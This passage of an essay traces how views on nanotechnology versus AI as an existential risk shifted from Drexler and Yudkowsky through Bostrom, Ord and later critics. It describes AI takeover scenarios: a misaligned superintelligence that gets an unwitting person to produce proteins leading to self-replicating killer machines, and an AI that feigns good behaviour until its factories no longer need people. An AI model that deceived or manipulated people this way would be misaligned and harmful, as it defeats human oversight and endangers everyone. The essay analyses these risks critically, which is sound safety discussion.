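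These results support Drexler more than Smalley. Drexler had said that an engineer who got the wrong product could change the conditions or the tool, and both changes worked. *Mechanosynthesis*, from the cryonics publication Biostasis, concludes that Smalley's "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" are design problems in these limited systems. Biostasis has an interest in the outcome, because cryonics depends on future technology to repair frozen bodies, but its conclusion is fair for these few reactions. Smalley's prediction that the list of reactions would be very short still holds, since the list so far consists of removing hydrogen, removing silicon, and adding carbon pairs to silicon or to other carbon.

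A nanofactory is still very far away. At 93% per step, ten steps in a row succeed about half the time, and a hundred steps less than once in a thousand attempts. Drexler's replicator had up to a billion atoms. Blue and colleagues found and removed a stray silicon atom, which is a first form of error correction. But each tool molecule works only once, and the experiments need a vacuum and temperatures of −196°C or below. Automation may speed up such work. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States has an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules.

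All of these results came after the ranking had changed. In the 2010s, the published research suggested that the field had almost stopped.

### AI stops being the rescuer

Yudkowsky's change of mind came mostly from thinking about AI's goals and had little to do with chemistry. In autobiographical posts on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008, he recalled that he had once expected any sufficiently intelligent mind to work out what was right and then do it. Around 2000 he began to study how to give an AI good goals, at first only as a precaution. Over the next few years he concluded that greater intelligence does not bring better goals, and that his original plan could have destroyed the world if it had succeeded. He wrote this account years later, and his messages from 1999 show more doubt than it suggests. He was already saying that how superintelligences would treat humanity was a coin flip.

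Yudkowsky no longer believed that rushing to build AI was worth the risk. In his chapter on AI in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, he argued that possible minds vary enormously, that people wrongly expect an AI to share human motives, and that an AI with carelessly chosen goals could kill everyone because it had other uses for their atoms. People would have to solve the problem of its goals before building it. He no longer treated nanotechnology as the main threat, but partly as something such an AI might build for itself. The same book still gave nanotechnology a separate chapter, *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk* by Phoenix and Treder (2008), on the dangers of molecular manufacturing.

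Bostrom returned to the question of which technology should come first in *Superintelligence* (2014). He still held that superintelligence could protect people from nanotechnology, but that nanotechnology could not protect them from superintelligence. But he now gave much more weight to the time people would need to solve the control problem, making sure that a superintelligence does what its makers intend. He distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk, such as an asteroid impact, builds up for as long as humanity remains vulnerable. A step risk comes with a single transition, such as building the first superintelligence, and rushing does not reduce it. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of the book, he thought the state risk of waiting was low compared with the step risk from AI.

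Suppose, for illustration, that other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year and that AI built today carries a 30% risk. Waiting 20 years adds about a 2% risk from those other dangers, so it lowers the total risk if the extra time brings the AI risk below about 28.6%. That is a much easier target than the 12.5% needed in the earlier example, where nanotechnology added a 20% risk before AI arrived. The case for waiting therefore depends on dangerous nanotechnology not arriving in the meantime, and slow progress in the laboratory made that easier to believe.

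Views of faster computers also reversed. In 1999 Yudkowsky had counted on nanocomputers as a fallback. Bostrom thought better hardware was probably bad on balance, because it would bring AI sooner and let people build it with less understanding of how it worked.

*Superintelligence 27* also records an objection from Kenzi Amodei. Nobody has seen signs of an alien civilisation, so something may stop civilisations before they spread through space. A hostile superintelligence is a poor candidate because it would probably spread too and be just as visible. If the obstacle lies in humanity's future, other dangers deserve more weight, especially those that come before AI. Grey goo that ate one planet and stopped could be such an obstacle. But the obstacle may equally lie in the past, perhaps in the origin of life. One reader also pointed out that an AI could destroy its makers without leaving their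 planet.

### From first place to "other risks"

Expectations about timing had reversed too. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology about ten years before AI. *Nanotech and AI*, a later, undated post from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded to prepare society for nanotechnology, guessed that real AI was about a decade off and real nanotechnology a decade after that. If AI was likely to come first anyway, there was no need to rush to build it before nanotechnology.

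GiveWell's 2015 review for its Open Philanthropy Project concluded that atomically precise manufacturing "does not yet pose a significant risk". Drexler and Phoenix thought a dangerous version might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed, but the other three experts GiveWell interviewed expected it to take longer. They also thought someone who watched the field closely would be very unlikely to be surprised, unless a government developed the technology in secret. That gave funders a reason to monitor nanotechnology and spend their money elsewhere.

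Bostrom was less relaxed about nanotechnology. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom, May 4, 2015* (2015), he was still troubled by grey goo and nanotechnological arms races, and he thought faster progress would probably increase existential risk. He also worried that nanotechnology might produce better computers and so speed up AI. By then, though, he considered AI the greater danger.

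In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at about 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. He discussed nanotechnology only briefly, under "other risks", and gave the whole category of other human-made risks about 1 in 50. Nanotechnology had tied with AI in 2008, but it was now part of a category that Ord considered five times less likely than AI to bring catastrophe. His estimates do not compare exactly with the Oxford survey, because they are one person's judgements and count the permanent loss of humanity's future as well as extinction.

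## 2022 to 2026: nanotechnology as a misaligned AI's tool, and the critics

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", an essay on why he expected advanced AI to kill everyone. Its best-known passage is about nanotechnology, which he now feared as a tool for a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from what its makers intended. The scenario appears near the top of the list in an edited copy on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, the former Singularity Institute). An AI much smarter than people designs some proteins and persuades someone who does not know their purpose to help produce them. The proteins assemble themselves into a crude factory, which builds better machines. Those machines build "diamondoid bacteria", which run on sunlight, make copies of themselves out of air, spread around the world and kill everyone at the same moment.

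Yudkowsky calls this a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. He chose nanotechnology because Drexler and others had already worked out in some detail what physics allows. A superintelligence might well find something better, but he thinks this would be enough. The argument depends on the machines being possible and the AI being able to build them quickly, but not on the AI following this particular plan.

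Yudkowsky was already telling a version of this story by about 2013. In it, an AI works out how proteins fold, uses them to make an artificial ribosome (the part of a cell that builds proteins), and then has each generation of machines build the next. titotal traced the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" to a Twitter post by Yudkowsky from September 2021. Critics of the early versions had asked how even a superintelligence could predict the way proteins fold. They were wrong about that step, because AlphaFold 2, a program from the AI company DeepMind, later did it. Yudkowsky reminded them of this in 2022. But AlphaFold 2 learned from a huge collection of protein shapes that experimenters had measured, and nobody has such a collection for diamondoid machines.

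Yudkowsky also uses nanotechnology in the essay to show how powerful an AI would need to be. He thinks that whoever first builds a safe AI will have to use it to stop everyone else from building an unsafe one. His example of a powerful enough act is having nanomachines destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on, though he says he doesn't recommend this. Nobody could train an AI for such a task by letting it fail a million times, so its good behaviour would have to carry over from training on much safer tasks. By 2022, then, he was imagining an AI that might use nanotechnology to save people from other AIs, whereas in 1999 he had wanted AI to save people from nanotechnology.

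### Are proteins weak?

Yudkowsky's case that such machines are possible starts with living things. He and Nate Soares set it out most fully in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Algae are solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide and can double their numbers in less than a day, so self-copying machines of that size already exist. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers could do far better because proteins are weak. A folded protein keeps its shape mostly through "the molecular equivalent of static cling", forces tens or hundreds of times weaker than the covalent bonds in diamond.

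Yudkowsky and Soares also explain why evolution never replaced proteins with something stronger. Evolution changes a design one mutation at a time, and each change has to be useful by itself. If an improvement needs five genes, each carried by 10% of a population, only one individual in 100,000 would have all five, so natural selection could hardly ever favour the combination. They say that the freely rotating wheel, though useful, evolved only three times, always at the scale of molecules. An arm that places atoms would be just as hard to evolve, since it is useless until it is complete. To show how much room there is for improvement, they cite a 1998 design by Freitas for an artificial red blood cell made of diamond or a similar crystal. In theory, it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural cells.

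Later in 2023, titotal objected that Yudkowsky had the chemistry of proteins wrong. A protein is a long chain of amino acids held together by covalent bonds. Weaker forces keep the chain folded, helped in some proteins by covalent links between sulphur atoms. Yudkowsky replied that a structure fails at its weakest points, just as thick steel beams joined by thin welds would break at the welds. This explains well why flesh is softer than diamond, but he had sometimes written as if living things hardly used covalent bonds, and he withdrew one such statement. In the 2025 supplement, he and Soares still put static cling first and mention the covalent chain only in a footnote.

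Another pseudonymous blogger, bhauth, pointed out in *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials* that strong bonds do not guarantee a strong material, because large objects usually break when cracks spread through them. In tests, thin films of manufactured diamond broke at 230 to 410 megapascals, and bhauth notes that large diamonds are not necessarily stronger than good wood of the same weight. A commenter replied that nanotechnology could build materials with the right fine structure to stop cracks, so that only bond strength would limit how strong they were. This is a fair point about what finished nanotechnology could make, but it assumes that somebody already has it.

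bhauth also doubted the example of the wheel. Cells contain many other rotating parts, including some that unwind DNA, so evolution seems to find rotation where rotation is useful. Most of the time, a part that moves back and forth is smaller and does the job as well.

### From proteins to diamond

The scenario begins with proteins and ends with diamondoid, so it needs a way to get from one to the other. Yudkowsky saw little reason to think that enzymes, the proteins that drive reactions in cells, could not make diamond. He thought evolution might never have found the right ones. bhauth called this "very wrong". Inside a diamond, every carbon atom is bonded to four others. Reactions that join carbon atoms under mild conditions rely on neighbouring groups of atoms to stabilise the half-finished product, and many form a temporary double bond. A carbon atom that already has three fixed bonds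 cannot form one. Adding the fourth therefore takes highly reactive fragments, which enzymes cannot keep stable. Animals make bone from calcium phosphate because its ingredients dissolve in water and proteins can carry them. A commenter who had thought enzymes might be able to make diamond looked for other routes and concluded that it would be very hard.

Recent experiments have succeeded in placing carbon on silicon in a cold vacuum. This makes Drexler's dry chemistry more believable, but not the idea that soft proteins in water could get it started.

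Stiffness causes a related difficulty. Enzymes are useful partly because they are flexible. They grip a molecule weakly, change shape around it and let it go, whereas a tool that holds its cargo by a covalent bond has to break that bond to release it. titotal doubted that a wobbly biological robot would handle such a tool better than a computer-controlled microscope does. Muireall, a commenter on titotal's post, explained that if the machinery were built from softer materials instead, parts would drift about, steps would often fail and constant repair would be needed, so the result would be much like existing life. Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends on a machine that proteins can build, directly or in stages, and that still far outperforms proteins. He and Soares suggest that proteins could make more precise tools, which could then work with stronger materials, but they do not say what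 those tools would be.

In November 2023 Yudkowsky told titotal that he now mostly spoke of "covalently bonded" bacteria, because the word "diamondoid" made people worry about the lack of known ways to assemble diamond. With the new term he no longer has to defend one material, but the term is confusing because ordinary bacteria are full of covalent bonds. It also doesn't explain how the proposed machines would be built.

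### How fast could an AI do it?

titotal guessed that Drexler-style nanofactories would take at least 60 years at the 2023 pace of research, if they were possible at all. AI would speed up some of the work, but titotal expected experiments to hold it back. The equations that govern atoms are too hard to solve exactly, so researchers use approximations, and a good simulation can still take weeks on a supercomputer. Then somebody has to order parts, prepare samples and work out why the last experiment failed. An AI that relied on human laboratories would have to go at their pace. If it wanted an automated laboratory instead, people would have to build that first, which would probably take years as well.

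Another critic, who runs a company that is trying to build Drexler's machines, argued that thought alone could not replace experiments. Fast simulations leave out some of the weak forces between molecules, and those forces matter a great deal in such machines. Reactions that worked in simulation have failed in the laboratory for this reason. An AI could invent better approximations, but without experiments it could not tell which to trust. Someone who disagreed gave 10,000 of the smartest engineers about a 40% chance of succeeding if they had a billion years to think, limited computing power and no useful experiments, while the critic thought they had no chance.

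Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, replied to titotal within hours. He agreed that ordinary human science would probably not produce nanofactories in our lifetimes. He cared about whether a million superintelligences could do it in a few years, because he expected people to face that situation. He thought they would have plenty of clever ideas and would be limited by either experimental data or computing power. Nobody knows how much of either they would need. It might be ten times what humanity has used so far or a million times, but Kokotajlo thought a million superintelligences could plausibly supply enough.

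| Question | Kokotajlo | titotal |
|---|---|---|
| Is a self-copying diamondoid factory physically possible? | about 80% | 0 to 10% |
| Is some self-copying machine far beyond ordinary life possible, in any material? | 95% | above 95% for something better than bacteria, but perhaps not much better |
| Will a very powerful nanofactory appear? | about 50%, and 5% for a diamondoid one | probably not within a few years, even with a million superintelligences |

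Kokotajlo gave diamondoid such low odds because the best possible material probably takes far more research than one that is good enough. He admitted he had made up his 50% figure and said titotal's numbers seemed no better founded.

A rough calculation shows how much the timeline depends on experiments. Suppose the job would take people 60 years, and AI cuts the time for every part to zero except a share f that must still go at human speed. The job then takes 60 × f years, so finishing within five years requires f to be below about 8%. If experiments make up a third of the work and nobody can speed them up, the job takes 20 years however capable the AI is. Kokotajlo would answer that a million superintelligences could run many experiments at once. That would help when there are many materials to test, but less when each experiment depends on the result of the previous one.

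The two also imagined different situations: titotal had in mind an AI working in secret, while Kokotajlo had in mind AIs with an obedient nation to work for them and no need to hide. titotal objected that that many AIs would have different goals and betray one another, and that some of the people would raise the alarm. A simpler difficulty is that AIs already in command of a nation have gone a long way towards taking over before they build any nanotechnology.

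Some of titotal's assumptions about AI are now out of date. In 2023, AI gave titotal some help, mainly with coding and bureaucratic applications. By February 2026, Clark (2026) was reporting in *Import AI 445* that AIs had solved proofs at the frontier of mathematics. titotal also thought a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 was far too optimistic, but that estimate now looks cautious. The 60-year argument also excluded an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly improve AI, for the next decade or so, which is no longer safe to do. All this supports Kokotajlo's view that ideas will be easy to produce, but it has less bearing on the experiments, because mathematical proofs don't need a laboratory.

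### Would an AI need it?

Some people who think AI is very dangerous consider this dispute unimportant because they expect weaker AIs to make humans obsolete before anyone builds a superintelligence that could invent nanofactories. A commenter on bhauth's post argued that AIs would turn on people openly only once they could keep their own computers running without human help. Advanced robots could make that possible, and a society that depends on them might supply the robots itself.

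Nanotechnology would still affect how much warning people get. If an AI can replace the world's factories and chip plants with something it grows in a laboratory, it could act soon after it becomes capable, and people might not notice in time. If it has to wait for robots, people have years to see the danger. Another commenter on the same post added that preventing a sudden takeover would require almost entirely different measures from preventing a gradual loss of control. The feasibility of this kind of nanotechnology therefore matters to anyone choosing between costly policies.

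*If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, a post on the forum LessWrong by someone who admits to knowing little physics, argues that other self-copying systems would have much the same effect as Drexler's nanotechnology. Even if nothing at the molecular scale can beat biology, an AI could engineer living things that build large machines, and some might build power stations or chip factories. A gram of DNA can store about 215 petabytes of designs for them. If this is impossible too, robot factories that make all their own parts could still replace human industry without breaking any law of physics. The post cites an estimate by Carl Feynman that such factories could double in number about every five weeks.

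At that rate, one factory would become more than a thousand in a year and more than a million in two. But the estimate may be very optimistic. One commenter guessed that a machine shop would need about five years to copy its contents, not counting electronics and other parts it could not make. Ordinary workshops buy most of their tools because the world economy makes them far faster than any one shop could. A self-copying factory would have to do without the world economy or, more likely, depend on it for a long time.

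The post argues persuasively that an AI could eventually do without people even if Drexler was wrong, but less persuasively that his being wrong would make little practical difference. Mines and factories are hard to hide. Another commenter expected that an AI dependent on them would behave perfectly and promise great things until the factories could run without people. If the AI were only slightly smarter than humans, though, people might get two or three chances to correct their mistakes. That contradicts a central claim of "AGI Ruin", that people will get only one chance.

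### What the 2025 book kept

The same commenter was glad that Yudkowsky had dropped "exotic nanotech as a primary threat vector" in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The commenter was about half right. Yudkowsky and Soares say in the supplement that they deliberately wrote the book's takeover story without any general ability to manufacture things atom by atom. They think humanity would lose to a superintelligence even if no such technology were possible.

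They still believe in nanotechnology. Chapter 9, set after the AI has won, includes artificial ribosomes and "tiny molecular machines". In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, another page of the supplement, they call these examples of molecular nanotechnology and describe the chapter as their best guess about what is physically possible. They still expect a superintelligence to find some technology at least as powerful as nanotechnology, and they think it could work out the engineering mostly by reasoning, with a fairly short period of testing. They also return to the old grey goo arithmetic, citing a calculation by Freitas in which tiny machines that live on sunlight and air multiply until they black out the sky in less than three days.

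This strengthens their case, because a reader who accepts everything titotal and bhauth say about chemistry can no longer dismiss the book's main argument on those grounds. But their case still includes the claim that experiments would hardly slow a superintelligence, which matters for any new technology, not only nanotechnology.

### Bostrom returns to timing

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asked again how soon people should want superintelligence, this time counting only the interests of people alive now. He assumed that they have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligence that turned out well could extend this to about 1,400 by curing disease and ageing. If the only choice were between building it today and never building it, building it would raise their life expectancy as long as the risk of it killing everyone was below about 97%.

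If safety research reduces the risk over time, waiting may be better. In his simplest model, the best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[ p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

where p is the risk today, r is the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the risk is 30% today and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about four and a half years. The risk would still be about 19% at that point. The model accepts such a high risk because each further year of waiting would cost about 2.5% of people their lives.

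Bostrom still says, as he did in 2003, that superintelligence could protect people from other dangers. He now mentions bioweapons and drone swarms, but neither the main text nor the bibliography names nanotechnology as a danger. Most of the urgency now comes from ordinary illness and old age. Nanotechnology appears only in a reference to Freitas's book *Nanomedicine*, which he cites to support the hope for cures.

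*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not settle the older question of how to minimise existential risk, because it leaves out future generations. Bostrom had planned to cover them too, but he explains in the forum version that he set this aside for later work, "which might never get done". Other researchers still list nanotechnology as a threat. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, includes it with bioweapons and drone swarms among the destructive technologies that very rapid AI progress could bring.
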